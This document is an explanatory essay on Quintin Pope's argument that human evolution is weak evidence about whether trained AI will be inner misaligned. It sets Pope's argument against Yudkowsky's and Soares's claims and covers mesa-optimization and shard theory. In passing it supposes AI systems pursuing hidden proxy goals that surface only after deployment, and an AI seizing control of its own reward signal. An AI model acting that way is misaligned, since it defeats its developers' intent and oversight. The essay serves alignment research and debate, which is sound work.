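# Quintin Pope's "Evolution is a bad analogy for AGI: inner alignment"

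## The evolution argument and Pope's answer to it

Quintin Pope, an AI alignment researcher, published the essay *Evolution is a bad analogy for AGI* on the forum LessWrong on 13 August 2022. Alignment is the work of getting AI systems to pursue the goals their developers intend. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can handle roughly the full range of intellectual tasks people can. People who worry that a trained AI will end up with goals nobody chose often point to human evolution, which produced creatures with little interest in spreading their genes. Pope thinks this is very weak evidence about AI, and that how a person comes to value things over a lifetime is much better evidence. The essay answers Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), who expects advanced AI to kill everyone unless something changes.

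### Outer objectives and inner values

Developers train a neural network rather than writing its behaviour by hand. They choose a measure of success or error and then run gradient descent, which repeatedly nudges each of the network's weights in the direction that lowers the error, or "loss". The outer objective is the measure that a process like this uses to select or adjust a system. The system's inner values are what it pursues itself, if it pursues anything. Inner misalignment is a mismatch between the outer objective and the inner values.

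Such a mismatch can stay hidden throughout training. Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, imagine an agent that earns reward for reaching doors in a maze where every door is red. An agent that seeks doors and an agent that seeks red things will score equally well. We can tell them apart only under a distribution shift, a change from the training situations to different ones. For example, if the maze had blue doors and some red objects that aren't doors, the agent's path would show which it was seeking.

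The same terms apply to evolution. Its outer objective is roughly inclusive genetic fitness, which measures how well an organism spreads its genes through its own offspring and its effect on relatives' offspring. People's inner values are things like food, sex, company and status. For most of human history, wanting sex led to children often enough that the difference between these values and evolution's objective hardly mattered. Then people invented contraception, and a great many used it to have sex without having children. Hubinger and colleagues call the decision to have no children only a possible example of misalignment with evolution. Their caution is fair, because a childless aunt can still raise her inclusive fitness by helping her nieces. But hardly anyone considers the spread of their relatives' genes when deciding to use contraception.

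### The argument under attack

Yudkowsky's version is item 16 of *AGI Ruin*, a numbered list of reasons for expecting disaster that he published in June 2022. Laid out as premises and a conclusion, it runs roughly like this:

1. Natural selection optimized our ancestors very hard for one simple and exact criterion, inclusive genetic fitness.
2. The humans who came out of that process do not explicitly pursue inclusive genetic fitness.
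3. This is the only case we know of in which an outer optimizing process produced a general intelligence.
4. Gradient descent resembles natural selection in the respects that matter here.
5. So training an AI hard on a loss function does not by itself produce an AI that keeps pursuing that loss function when its circumstances change.

Yudkowsky does not state in item 16 that gradient descent resembles natural selection, though he asserts it a few items later. This is the premise Pope disputes.

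How much the argument needs that premise depends on how strong a conclusion one wants. Yudkowsky is immediately arguing against the assumption that heavy training on a simple concept produces perfect inner alignment on that concept. One counterexample is enough to show that optimization doesn't guarantee this, and evolution supplies one. *The Evolution Argument Sucks* (2026), a critic's essay, reconstructs the argument as a forecast: evolution is like a loss function, humans don't want to minimize that loss, therefore AIs will not want to minimize theirs. A single case supports that forecast only if it is representative. Pope's reasons mainly weaken the forecast and do little to weaken the counterexample.

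Pope's quotation also leaves out part of item 16. Right after appealing to the one known case, Yudkowsky adds that he sees deep theoretical reasons to expect a repeat, in which a search with limited resources finds solutions that merely score well on the objective before it finds any that are internally aligned with it. He doesn't derive this in item 16, but Hubinger and colleagues give one reason to take it seriously, because they point out that proxies take less computation. A child who cared only about genetic fitness would have to work out that stubbing a toe slightly lowers the chance of reproducing twenty years later, while a child who dislikes pain can skip the calculation. If training also favours proxies that are easy to compute, inner misalignment could be common in AI even if evolution were a hopeless analogy, so Pope's essay alone cannot settle whether to expect it.

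### Where the argument came from

The observation about humans is much older than the argument about AI. In *Adaptation-Executers, not Fitness-Maximizers* (2007), Yudkowsky adopted a maxim from the evolutionary psychologists John Tooby and Leda Cosmides that organisms carry out adaptations rather than maximize fitness. His main example is the taste bud. Fifty thousand years ago, a liking for sugar and fat steered people towards scarce calories. Taste buds haven't changed since, but calories are now plentiful, and people eat ice cream that harms them. Someone deliberately trying to spread their genes wouldn't eat a cookie unless they were starving.

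Hubinger and colleagues turned this into a framework for machine learning. They call the training process the base optimizer and its criterion the base objective. If the trained network itself searches through options for the ones that score well by some internal criterion, they call the network a mesa-optimizer and its criterion the mesa-objective. Simplifying their notation a little, and assuming that the network is good at getting what it is after:

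training picks the network θ that maximizes E[O_base(π_θ)], where π_θ is the policy that maximizes E[O_mesa(π | θ)]

Here π_θ is the network's behaviour and E stands for the expected value. The base objective scores the behaviour alone. The mesa-objective comes in only through the behaviour it leads to, so training cannot distinguish two networks that want different things and act the same. (The "inner values" of Pope's essay are a looser notion, and don't require a network to run an explicit search.)

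The paper uses evolution as its illustration, with natural selection as the base optimizer and human brains as mesa-optimizers. A footnote calls this "an evocative analogy" and, to some extent, an existence proof, but says it probably won't survive intense scrutiny. By 2022 the analogy had a larger role. In *A central AI alignment problem*, Nate Soares, a colleague of Yudkowsky's at MIRI, called the move from apes bred for fitness to humans who invent condoms "the central analogy" for the "sharp left turn" he expects from AI, in which an AI's abilities suddenly extend to many new domains while its alignment does not.

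### How the reply took shape

Steven Byrnes, who studies how AGI might resemble the brain, had objected to the analogy before Pope, in *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI* (2021). His argument was about engineering. Under the analogy, programmers write an outer algorithm that automatically searches for an inner one. The search does most of the design work, and the inner algorithm it finds is the AGI, which can then run without the outer one. Byrnes doubted that all of this would be true of AGI development. He argued that nobody built aircraft by breeding flying machines over many generations, and that people had invented every major learning algorithm themselves.

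Pope proposed a different analogy. In it, the human genome corresponds to the programmers' code, and within-lifetime learning, meaning the changes that experience and reward make to one individual's brain, corresponds to the training run. The way an adult thinks and acts corresponds to the trained system. Evolution corresponds only to the engineers who write the code.

Byrnes expected very difficult inner alignment problems on either picture and said he had no idea which would make safe AGI easier. He also described a way the evolution analogy might hold after all, though he thought it unlikely. Training could produce a model that starts with a broad understanding of the world and then keeps extending it, open-endedly, with no more help from the training algorithm.

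Pope applied Byrnes's correspondences, which concerned how people will build AGI, to the question of what AGI will value. He was responding to another post by Soares, *On how various plans miss the hard bits of the alignment challenge* (2022), which reviewed other researchers' proposals and found that most avoided the problem of the sharp left turn. Soares wrote that an AI trained to make diamonds would by default wander off and do something else, much as humans wandered off and invented birth control. Pope's reply, a comment posted in July 2022, already contained most of the later essay.

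The essay came out a month later as the fourth of twelve posts in *Shard Theory*, a series by Pope, Turner and colleagues (2022). Shard theory is an account of how rewards build up a person's values, and the series opens with a post on humans as a neglected source of evidence about alignment. Pope saved the sharp left turn for a second part, *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (April 2023), which won first prize in a contest run by the funder Open Philanthropy. *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence* mentions the prize when explaining the reason for replying.

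### Three relations and five reasons

Pope starts from the thing we would like to predict and asks which known case looks most like it. There are three relations in play:

- **Evolution to human values.** Selection for inclusive genetic fitness leads, by way of the learning process and reward circuitry that genes build, to what a person values.
- **Human learning to human values.** One person's learning process, reward circuitry and surroundings lead to what that person values.
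- **AI learning to AI values.** One AI's learning process, reward function and training environment lead to what that AI values.

Reward circuitry means the largely inborn parts of the brain that turn experiences into reinforcement. Nobody can yet observe how an AGI's values form, so one has to reason from the human cases, and the usual argument reasons from evolution. Pope objects that evolution never optimized anyone's values directly. It optimized the equipment with which people acquire values. Once you know a particular person's learning process, reward circuitry and environment, evolution has nothing to add about what that person values. Statisticians say that the nearer causes "screen off" the more distant one:

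P(values | learning process, reward circuitry, environment, evolution) = P(values | learning process, reward circuitry, environment)

That is probably right, but it doesn't get Pope very far. It holds for causal chains in general. Fix every weight in a trained network and its training history has nothing to add about how it will respond to a given input, and yet training is exactly what one would study to learn how networks get their goals. So the case rests on the five reasons that Pope gives for preferring human learning as evidence:

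1. Gradient descent adjusts an AI's thinking directly, as learning adjusts a person's, while evolution reaches human thinking only through the genes.
2. Billions of people have each formed values from their own rewards and surroundings, and the human species evolved once.
3. The differences among people cover more of the space of possible learning processes than a single evolutionary history does (though still a small corner of it).
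4. Scientists can observe human learning today and experiment on it, while the selection pressures on our ancestors are mostly guesswork.
5. Evolution had next to no chance of making people value inclusive genetic fitness, because no ancestral human had the concept.

The points about likeness, quantity and breadth were already in the July comment, and the one about ease of access was new in August. The point about the missing concept, which Pope credits to his co-author Alex Turner, had been a footnote. The other points are reasons to think evolution is a poor source of evidence compared with human learning. This one undercuts the evidence from evolution, because if evolution could not have succeeded, we can infer little from its failure about a process that could.

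Yudkowsky had anticipated this general kind of reply in item 15 of *AGI Ruin*. He predicted that readers would point to some technical difference between gradient descent and evolution, and would then rely on other data points in which no outer process had produced a general intelligence. In Yudkowsky's view, a child who is learning is running an intelligence that evolution had already made. Much of the later dispute is about whether to choose the comparison by mechanism, as Pope does, or by result, as Yudkowsky does.

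### What the weights measure

Pope also put numbers on how much each source should shape our expectations about the link between outer objectives and inner values.

| Source of evidence | July 2022 comment | August 2022 essay |
|---|---|---|
| Human learning to human values | 66% | 60% |
| Evolution to human values | 4% | 4% |
| Everything else | 30% | 36% |

"Everything else" includes economics, microbial ecology, politics, game theory and current results in machine learning. Pope called the estimate "not very deeply considered" and did not derive it from anything. It's best read as expressing his attitude that human learning should count about fifteen times as much as evolution.

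Pope later added a note to the essay saying that he had shifted his weights "quite a lot" towards results in machine learning after learning more about deep learning theory and inductive biases (the tendency of a learning method to settle on some solutions over others). The note gives no new figures, but evolution's weight was only four points, so most of the shift must have come from human learning and the other fields on the list. This weakens the essay's case for human learning as the main guide but leaves its case against evolution unchanged.

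Pope's 4% is the weight he would give evolution when predicting AGI, not a claim about where human values come from. One commenter took it to mean that evolution accounts for 4% of human values, and asked whether a snake with human-level intelligence, raised in human society, would then be 96% aligned with humanity. Pope corrected this reading and said he expects the snake to turn out very different from its classmates, because it lacks human-like reward circuitry and would learn to value other things from the same experiences. On his account, genes matter a great deal, but their influence is already part of the relation between human learning and human values because they build the reward circuitry.

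Pope does not claim that humans are inner aligned, or that they show inner alignment to be easy. If the outer objective of human learning is the activation of reward circuitry, he counts people as misaligned with it. Most people would refuse to press a button that stimulated their reward circuitry to the maximum but also killed a beloved relative, because they act on values they already have. A reader of the July comment took him to be saying that inner misalignment is easier to prevent than evolution suggests. Pope answered that he did believe this, but had been claiming that inner values depend on outer objectives in a predictable way, whether or not the two match. He was glad that they don't match in this case. He expected that a powerful AI that reliably pursued reward in every environment would seize control of its own reward signal as soon as it could.

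## What human evolution shows about the goals of trained systems

Pope's first reason for setting evolution aside was that it reaches human thinking only through genes and the learner they build, while gradient descent works on an AI's thinking directly. He spelled this out further in *My Objections to “We’re All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky”* (2023), a long reply to a podcast interview, where he divides every learning system into three levels:

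| Level | What it does | In humans | In AIs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | Sets up the learning process | Genome | Training code |
| Middle | Stores what the learner has picked up | Connections between neurons | Weights |
| Bottom | Applies it to the present situation | Neural activity | Activations |

Evolution acts on the top row and gradient descent on the middle row. What one generation learns doesn't pass into the genes, so the next has to learn it again. Pope allows that the genome does directly wire up the heartbeat and probably a few reflexes, such as pulling a hand away from a hot stove. A contributor to the LessWrong discussion *natural selection vs gradient descent* similarly compared the evolution of minds to gradient descent on the hyperparameters, the settings that govern a training run.

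Pope also points to a difference in scale. The human genome has about 3.2 billion base pairs, while the largest neural networks have hundreds of billions of weights or more, and the brain has even more connections. Systems with many more adjustable parts learn differently, so he would rather compare a network with a brain than with a genome.

James Payor disputed how much this matters in a comment on Nate Soares's *Humans aren't fitness maximizers* (2022). He argued that gradient descent has no separate "values module" to adjust. It makes whatever small changes improve the score and, like evolution, is not sensitive to how the system gets its results. He expected it to build up a cognitive mess that later training wouldn't clean up. As possible evidence, he said that language models are hard to retrain to fill gaps in the middle of a text, though they learn this easily if trained on it from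 the start. Pope replied that his point was about timescale, not local search or efficiency. He argued that evolution can influence values only indirectly, because they form within a lifetime and evolution doesn't act on that timescale.

I don't think these points conflict. Pope shows that evolution had worse tools than developers have. Payor argues that the better tools still don't let developers see the system's goals. Gradient descent can change any weight in the maze-running agent, but nothing in training favors an agent that seeks the door over one that seeks red things. So Pope's first reason suggests that training should fit values to objectives more closely than evolution did, but not how closely.

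### What screening off leaves in place

The "screening off" in Pope's argument is also known as conditional independence. For example, your parents' genes help predict your blood type, but once you know your own genes, theirs don't improve the prediction.

Now suppose a couple wants to know what blood type their future child will have. There are no child's genes to read yet, so the parents' genes are the best evidence available. People who want to predict the values of an AI nobody has designed yet are in a similar position, because they don't know what learning process and rewards it will have. The full calculation has two parts:

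P(V | G, E) = Σ_C P(V | C, E) × P(C | G)

V is the learner's values, E is the environment it learns in, C is its equipment (its learning process and reward system), and G is the criterion by which an outer process chose that equipment. The first factor describes what values a given set of rewards produces, and Pope is right to prefer evidence from human learning on that question. The second describes what equipment results when something chooses it for a further purpose. Screening off doesn't affect this second factor, and evolution is evidence about it.

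The second factor matters for AI because developers don't want high reward for its own sake. They choose a reward function they hope will produce something else, such as an honest assistant, and they can choose badly. Evolution is still a poor guide to how badly they might choose, because engineers can look at what a reward function has produced and quickly write another.

### A value that selection couldn't reach

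Pope's fifth reason, the missing concept, would explain people's indifference to fitness without any general tendency for learning to go wrong. The biologist Richard Lewontin set out three conditions for natural selection, which the essay *the selfish machine* lists as variation in a trait, heritability, and differences in survival and reproduction that depend on the trait. Pope argues that valuing fitness failed the first. Biologists' standard formula for the response to selection, the breeder's equation, shows why that is fatal:

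R = h² × S

R is the change in a trait's average from one generation to the next. S, the selection differential, is the parents' average minus the whole population's average. Heritability, h², is the share of the trait's variation that comes from genetic differences parents can pass on. If maize plants average 200 cm, a grower breeds only from plants averaging 220 cm, and heritability is 0.4, the next crop will average 0.4 × 20 = 8 cm taller.

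Suppose the trait is how much a person values inclusive genetic fitness. If no ancestral human had the concept, everyone scored zero, including those who became parents. S and R are then both zero, however many children the value would have brought. Heritability is undefined because the trait doesn't vary. A mutation could have introduced the value only by making the concept inborn. Hubinger and colleagues pointed out in 2019 that this would require an inborn model of DNA and of everything that affects fitness, since early humans couldn't infer these things from what they saw. Pope compares evolution's task to landing a plane at a particular airport when you can only shape the fuselage at takeoff and don't know where the airport is.

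However, ancestral humans did have concepts close to fitness. Payor mentioned "multitude of my descendants" and "power of my family", and said he held some of these values himself. Pope agreed that related concepts existed and replied that people are more likely to value them than fitness itself.

That concession weakens his argument more than he seems to think. Suppose, with invented numbers, that people's desire for descendants averages 5 on a scale of 10, that the average weighted by number of children is 5.2, and that heritability is 0.25. The average then rises by 0.05 a generation, or a full point in about 500 years. Over human prehistory, such a desire should have climbed close to the top of the scale. Yet, as the commenter cubefox observed under Soares's post, most couples in rich countries could have more than five children but have fewer than 1.5 on average. The missing concept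 explains why nobody wanted to maximize inclusive genetic fitness as such, but not why so few people are desperate for descendants. Perhaps sex and affection for babies already accounted for most reproduction, so wanting descendants in the abstract added little.

In a comment on Pope's essay, Nora Belrose suggested that human learning aims at roughly the things that helped fitness in the ancestral environment, such as cooperation, sex and sweet food, and that people are pretty well aligned with that aim. Wei Dai asked why evolution had produced such imperfect proxies, which must sometimes have reduced fitness even then. He guessed that fitness itself was too hard a target and that evolution arrived at others that were "easy enough" and "good enough", at least until pornography, birth control and processed food appeared. Evolution also had millions or billions of training runs, with little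 chance that one failure would cause a global catastrophe.

Belrose answered that fitness makes a terrible learning target because the feedback is sparse and mostly arrives after death. Food, love and revenge give dense feedback within a lifetime, so an evolved creature should expect to have values that are easy to learn. She concluded that "evolution suggests alignment should be easy." That conclusion follows only if what we want from AI is also easy to learn, which Dai doubted. He cares about doing what is right and about good philosophy, and even professional philosophers disagree about what those are.

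In an older essay collected on the site Read the Sequences, Yudkowsky had asked Dai's question of why evolution didn't build agents who care only about fitness and would give up sweets as soon as sweets became harmful. Part of his answer was that it is hard to build a mind that reasons well enough about consequences. Today's AI systems reason much better than early humans' ancestors did, so this explanation for proxies is weaker in their case.

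### Ice cream

On the podcast, Yudkowsky again used ice cream as an example, contrasting it with the honey and cooked gazelle that our ancestors evolved to want. Pope explains that ancestors who ate sugary and fatty food left more offspring, so evolution favoured circuitry that rewards eating it. When a modern child tries ice cream, that circuitry fires, and the child becomes more inclined to seek out ice cream. Pope's lesson for AI is simply not to reward it for bad actions, though he admits that this isn't easy.

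He then separates two situations that people tend to run together:

- Someone trains a system in environment A and moves it to environment B, where it behaves differently.
- Someone trains a system in A, then trains a fresh copy from the start in B, and the two behave differently.

Developers worry that one system might act differently in two settings, because an AI that behaves well in testing might not do so once it is in use. Pope says that ice cream instead shows a difference between two systems with different training. People who love ice cream today grew up with it and were rewarded for eating it, while their gazelle-hunting ancestors were not. Two systems with different training usually differ more than one system does across two settings, so treating our evolutionary past as "training" makes AI look less predictable than it is.

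This is right about a person's tastes, but evolution shaped the reward circuitry in the ancestral world, and it now operates almost unchanged in the modern one. The circuitry is therefore one system that misfires in a new setting. A commenter on the post made much the same point. A rule that rewards good ancestral food and a rule that rewards anything sweet and fatty would have given the same results for everything an ancestor could find to eat, so selection could not favor one over the other.

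AI has an equivalent of this circuitry. Pope himself notes that developers often use learned reward functions without knowing exactly what those functions reward. If one of them rewards a new and harmful behavior, the AI will learn it for the same reason that children learn to like ice cream.

### Whether people pursue fitness, and whether evolution did

Some readers thought that people do maximize fitness. Soares replied in October 2022 by asking whether they would make the same choices as a real fitness maximizer. Such a maximizer would let someone replace its enjoyment of art and beautiful scenery with a module that finds food and safety by mechanical reasoning, with more foresight, if they also made it more attractive to make up for any mates it might lose. It would protest that almost everything of value was gone if its children moved into silicon and no longer had genomes. It would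 also agree to die right now so that something else could use its atoms to spread its genes as efficiently as possible.

Martin Randall objected that you can't discover what a mind optimizes by asking it about hypotheticals, because refusing a hypothetical offer is socially wise and so may itself increase fitness. Shoshannah Tekofsky said that she knew people who based all their major decisions on the number and quality of their offspring, and that evolution was still "retraining" the rest of us for a world with birth control.

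What people do is better evidence than what they say. Ben Pace pointed out that a woman bent on spreading her genes could have other women carry her eggs, and might have tens of thousands of children. Sperm banks have to pay their donors, although Randall found that they accept only 1–10% of applicants, so donating isn't the free opportunity it appears to be. An article in Discover recounts how the sociobiologists of the 1970s described the brain as a fitness maximizer, and rejects the idea by pointing to contraception, adoption and vows of celibacy. Soares is clearly right about this. (His further claim, that an AI which related to goodness as we relate to fitness would ruin the future, depends on what happens under extreme optimization.)

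In 2023 Kaj Sotala, another LessWrong writer, disputed the other half of the argument, that evolution optimized our ancestors for fitness. In his view natural selection favours particular traits, and fitness measures how strongly it favours them. When soot darkened English cities, birds could spot pale peppered moths more easily, and selection favoured dark ones. When the air cleared, it favoured pale ones again. He also imagined a breeder who likes pale moths. The population starts with 120 copies of a "light" gene variant and 80 of a "dark" one, and after a round of breeding there are 5,400 and 2,600. The light variant's fitness is 5,400/120 = 45 and the dark one's is 2,600/80 = 32.5. But it would be strange to say the breeder was optimizing for fitness, since whatever a breeder selects for has the higher fitness by definition.

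On this view, people have mostly kept the desires evolution gave them. They care about their children but have always weighed them against other things. Some forager societies limited family size by infanticide long before modern contraception. Sotala thought the human case might even be weak evidence that an AI would keep its trained values as it grew more capable.

In the main reply to his post, a commenter accepted most of the biology but denied that it helped. Drives like curiosity, altruism and the fear of death barely specify how to satisfy them, so they can produce entirely new behaviour when the world changes. For nearly all of history nobody could seriously try to eradicate a disease, and then people wiped out smallpox. The commenter argued that an AI with drives this abstract could surprise its developers whether or not its training had a single fixed target. Sotala answered that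 people in the distant past would have understood the wish to end a disease and might have cheered the doctors on. He thought we would generally be happy with an AI whose values carried over to new situations as recognizably as that.

Another commenter, Gwern, returned to sperm donation, noting that a man can have hundreds of children this way with very little effort, and that the men reading the thread knew this but weren't donating. Sotala said that no sperm banks existed in the ancestral environment, so evolution never selected for using them. That explains the behaviour well, but it is close to what the pessimists fear, because training also reinforces particular behaviours in particular situations, while developers care about something more general. Although it may be wrong to say that evolution failed at its goal, because it never had one, developers do have a goal and can fail to achieve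 it.

### What Yudkowsky and Soares have answered

Yudkowsky's direct response to Pope was short. When *My Objections* came out in March 2023, he commented that it was "kinda long" and asked for its strongest point. Pope named a passage about whether current AIs improve themselves, but said he most wanted a reply on evolution. Yudkowsky replied to the self-improvement passage, saying Pope had misunderstood his claim, which was only that GPT-4 doesn't get smarter each time somebody runs it. Pope added this correction to his post and explained why he still disagreed.

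Yudkowsky also complained that critics were picking on an unrehearsed podcast, and suggested they choose one item from *AGI Ruin* instead. Pope pointed out that he had responded to item 16 seven months earlier, in *Evolution is a bad analogy for AGI*. Yudkowsky's replies in the exchange didn't address the argument about evolution.

He and Soares used the comparison again in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), a book for general readers that calls for a halt to developing superintelligence. According to AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”*, the book's fourth chapter, "You Don't Get What You Train For", uses evolution to warn against the natural assumption that repeatedly selecting AIs that respond in a friendly way will produce friendly AIs. They also say that engineers understand how an AI's weights relate to its behaviour even less well than biologists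 understand how DNA relates to behaviour. They suggest that a powerful AI's preferences might differ each time somebody trained it.

The book's online *Resources for Chapter 4* skips over the objection that gradient descent isn't natural selection, listing the difference among the questions that the chapter covers implicitly. It doesn't reply separately to Pope's two-level argument. Critics have found this sort of thing exasperating. In the fictional dialogue *The Standard Analogy*, one character promises empirical evidence and brings up human evolution, and the other complains that she had hoped for research on gradient descent.

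### Selective breeding as a rival comparison

In 2022, Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, called natural selection a fairly weak analogy, mainly because developers can deliberately shape training. He thought animal breeding was a better one. He expected that humans bred to be friendly and to accept correction would quite likely turn out that way across the current range of human behaviour. If the smartest of the friendly humans kept running the breeding programme carefully, he thought it might break down only at a level far beyond current human abilities.

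Breeding is relevant to the choice of a reward system for a purpose, which is the part of the calculation that screening off doesn't affect. A breeder knows what the animals are for, decides which traits to reward, and can change the criterion if the puppies turn out vicious.

After the book appeared, a critic asked how MIRI answered the breeding comparison. A staff member gave a personal reply, using the example of a tiger's bright orange coat. The colour doesn't matter for hunting because deer can barely tell orange from green, so selection left the coat conspicuous to humans. The staff member added that dog breeders also get results they didn't ask for, such as pugs that struggle to breathe, and that a neural network can vary in far more ways than a dog can. The critic responded that networks don't vary freely, because gradient descent favours simple functions, and different training runs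 often arrive at similar internal representations. The staff member agreed that this bias exists but doubted that it was strong enough, given that developers don't know how to choose data that specifies what they want. Only research on neural networks could settle this disagreement.

A later LessWrong essay, written against the book's fourth chapter, uses dogs to argue that breeding can shape behavior. Compared with wolves, dogs have smaller adrenal glands and lower levels of the stress hormone cortisol, and they respond strongly to human faces. Many modern breeds rarely attack people unprovoked. According to the essay, gradient descent should do better than breeding, because a breeder must wait for a useful mutation while gradient descent adjusts every weight on every example. It can also give a network complex concepts that would be very hard to breed into a genome, though having a concept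 of human welfare doesn't guarantee that the network will act on it. Developers also have an advantage over parents, because a child's brain may reward lying or bullying whatever the parents do, while developers can choose what to reward.

The essay doesn't conclude that a superintelligent dog would be safe. Such a dog might replace us with owners who would love it more and play with it longer. Breeders selected dogs for how they behave around the people they live with, and no dog has ever had the power to choose different people.

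## What human learning shows about values and growing ability

Pope prefers evidence from how people come to value things over their lifetimes. Shard theory, which Pope and colleagues set out in their 2022 series, tries to explain how this happens. A shard is a learned influence on decisions that becomes active only in some situations. CHAI's short summary, *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), gives the example of a friend's smile, which activates a person's reward circuitry. The brain then strengthens the thoughts that led to the smile, such as deciding to see the friend or tell a joke.

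### How rewards become values

Suppose a two-year-old girl meets a neighbour's dog.

1. Her brain constantly predicts what she will see, hear and feel next. Getting better at this gives her a concept of a dog, because dogs move and sound unlike anything else she knows.
2. She strokes the dog, and its warm fur activates her reward circuitry.
3. Her brain strengthens the thoughts that came just before, such as noticing the dog and deciding to walk up to it.
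4. These thoughts come more easily the next time she sees a dog. After many such meetings she asks to visit the neighbour, and she protests when another child pulls the dog's tail.

Before the reward, she was thinking about the dog, not about reward, so she comes to value dogs. In a 2023 interview on the podcast AXRP, Pope described reward as the chisel that shapes a person's values, not as what the person values.

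This would explain some behaviour that makes little sense if people have one fixed set of preferences. Someone on a diet might hide the Oreos at the back of a cupboard, which would be pointless if she simply weighed their taste against her health. Pope's explanation is that seeing an Oreo activates one shard, while thinking about her future activates others, which steer her away from situations where the Oreo shard would control her behaviour.

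Past reward alone isn't enough to predict what an animal will seek, though. Pope told Daniel Filan, the host of AXRP, about an experiment in which researchers sprayed very salty water into rats' mouths. The rats learned to run away from the sprayer. The researchers then injected them with a compound that imitates severe salt deprivation, and the rats went straight to the sprayer, although it had only ever given them unpleasant experiences. Pope thinks the genome sets up the brain to learn what predicts salt, and then makes those things attractive when the body needs salt.

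### Billions of people with similar reward circuitry

Pope's argument from quantity set billions of people against a single evolutionary history. But people share most of their reward circuitry, so they aren't billions of independent cases. Statisticians correct for this kind of overlap with an effective sample size:

n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

Here n is the number of cases and ρ is the correlation between any two of them, which is 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if they are identical. Suppose we want to know how closely values follow rewards in learning minds of all kinds, and the correlation between two people is 0.1 because of what all humans have in common. (This figure is invented and may well be too low.) Eight billion people then provide about as much evidence as ten independent cases, which is more than one case would provide but far less than eight billion independent cases would.

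The overlap matters less if the question is how upbringing affects someone with ordinary human reward circuitry. People's upbringings vary enormously, so billions of lives provide a lot of evidence on that question. But developers also have to choose an AI's reward function, and human lives provide little evidence about what would happen with a very different one.

A reader of Pope's July 2022 comment raised this problem, and Pope answered with the example of people born blind. They get no rewards that depend on sight, and their brains use the visual cortex for other things. Evolution is unlikely to have adapted brains to this, since most blind people probably died young in the ancestral environment. Yet their values are much like everyone else's. On AXRP he added that people who have had only one brain hemisphere since soon after birth behave almost exactly as others do. These cases are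 good evidence that human values can survive large changes in a brain's input and layout. However, blind people still have the circuitry that responds to touch, food and company, which probably matters more for their morals than sight does.

People also differ much less in ability than the animals evolution has produced. The gap between an average adult and a genius is tiny compared with the gap between a worm and a human. So although human learning provides evidence from a wider range of upbringings, evolution covers a far wider range of intelligence. This matters because the worry about AI is largely about what happens to its values as it gets much smarter, and nobody has observed a person becoming a thousand times smarter.

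Pope is more convincing when he says that human learning is easier to study than evolution. But the same reasoning favours studying neural networks over people, because researchers can change a network's reward, repeat the training and compare the results, which they can't do with a child. In a footnote to his 2023 sequel, Pope said that he doesn't even consider human learning all that informative, and that being more informative than evolution is a very low bar.

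### Predictable but not aligned

Pope infers from human learning that people's values have a lot in common with the experiences they have found rewarding. Someone who grew up showing affection for dogs probably doesn't want a future without dogs, or one in which dogs suffer. Pope thinks that person would be very unlikely to wipe out dogs if they gained enormous power over the future. He doesn't think greater abilities by themselves make someone's values alien, but he says the outcome depends on the person, since many people would harm themselves by recklessly modifying their own minds.

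Shard theory also explains why most people would refuse to press Pope's button, which maximizes reward but kills a beloved relative. They have never pressed it, so reward hasn't built a shard in favour of pressing it, while years of shared experience have built shards that favour the relative. Refusing doesn't maximize reward, but anyone who knew the person refusing could have predicted it. This is why Pope calls the relation between rewards and values predictable without calling it aligned. For AI, this suggests that developers could produce the values they want by choosing the right rewards, even though the AI wouldn't value reward itself.

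It is less clear how far the predictions reach. Filan mentioned that he is a vegan, but not because he dislikes the taste of meat. Pope suggested that people learn to prefer consistent moral principles, which can lead them to extend their concern to animals. Many people who love dogs eat pork. Some of them stop after thinking about pigs, and it would be hard to predict which ones from their childhood rewards. An AI that thinks about its own values could surprise its developers in the same way. Pope also acknowledged that shard theory can't rule out bad values, because some people are evil and the theory has to account for them too.

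### A designer called Ev

Steven Byrnes agrees that human learning is a better comparison than evolution, but he draws a more pessimistic lesson from it. He imagines a demigod called Ev who designs humans 100,000 years ago and wants them to have high inclusive genetic fitness. She gives them a powerful learning algorithm and decides what will reward or punish them. She makes injuries painful so that people avoid them, and sweet food pleasant, especially when people are hungry. She tests the design in Africa, adjusts it until it works, and leaves.

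When Ev comes back in 2025, much of what she finds surprises her. Some people care intensely about their tattoos or the position of Jupiter. Others dislike the drives she gave them and take Ozempic to suppress their hunger. She gave people a taste for novelty so that they would explore the land around them, but they satisfy it indoors with video games. In this story, Ev stands for AI developers and human learning stands for AI training, as it does in Pope's own comparison. Natural selection plays no part in the story, so Pope's objections to using it as an analogy don't apply.

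Pope could reply that each person's tastes still follow from their rewards. A teenager who loves video games has found playing them rewarding. But Ev couldn't have used this rule to predict the teenager's tastes, because she didn't know anyone would invent video games. If an AI can transform its own surroundings, developers who want to predict its values have to predict those surroundings too.

A commenter on Byrnes's story pointed out that much has stayed the same. People still try to avoid injury, even from dangers Ev never thought of, such as car crashes. The commenter expected an AI to keep a rule against killing humans in the same way, because almost all AI training would reinforce it so heavily. Ev also left people alone for 100,000 years, while developers can watch their systems and intervene. Byrnes considered this difference important, but doubted that people would stay involved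 at every step once AIs could make open-ended progress by themselves.

### When small differences become large

Soares thinks any mismatch between an AI's goals and ours will probably grow once the AI leaves training and starts optimizing hard. His reason is that the best outcome by a given measure often lies at an extreme, where measures that agree in ordinary cases can disagree widely.

Turner replied that this kind of argument seems to prove too much. He imagined a copy of himself that also values coffee, enough to spend $40 a month on it, and is happy with that on reflection. He asked whether this difference would make them badly misaligned if one of the two gained great power, and he clearly thinks it wouldn't.

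A small calculation shows when each of them is right. Suppose an AI has 100 units of resources to divide between art (a) and friendship (f). People value the two equally, but the AI gives art a weight of 0.6 and friendship 0.4.

- **Constant returns.** If every unit is worth as much as the last, the AI maximizes 0.6a + 0.4f by spending all 100 units on art. A modest difference in weights has wiped out friendship, as Soares fears.
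- **Diminishing returns.** If each extra unit adds less than the one before, the AI might maximize 0.6 ln a + 0.4 ln f. It then spends 60 units on art and 40 on friendship, which people would find only slightly worse than 50 and 50. The proportions stay the same however large the total gets.

On AXRP, Pope said that people care less about each additional copy of the same thing. If AIs inherit this feature of human values, Turner's reply works for differences in weight, but not for something the AI gives no weight at all, because the AI then has no reason to devote any resources to it under either formula.

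### Culture and the jump in human ability

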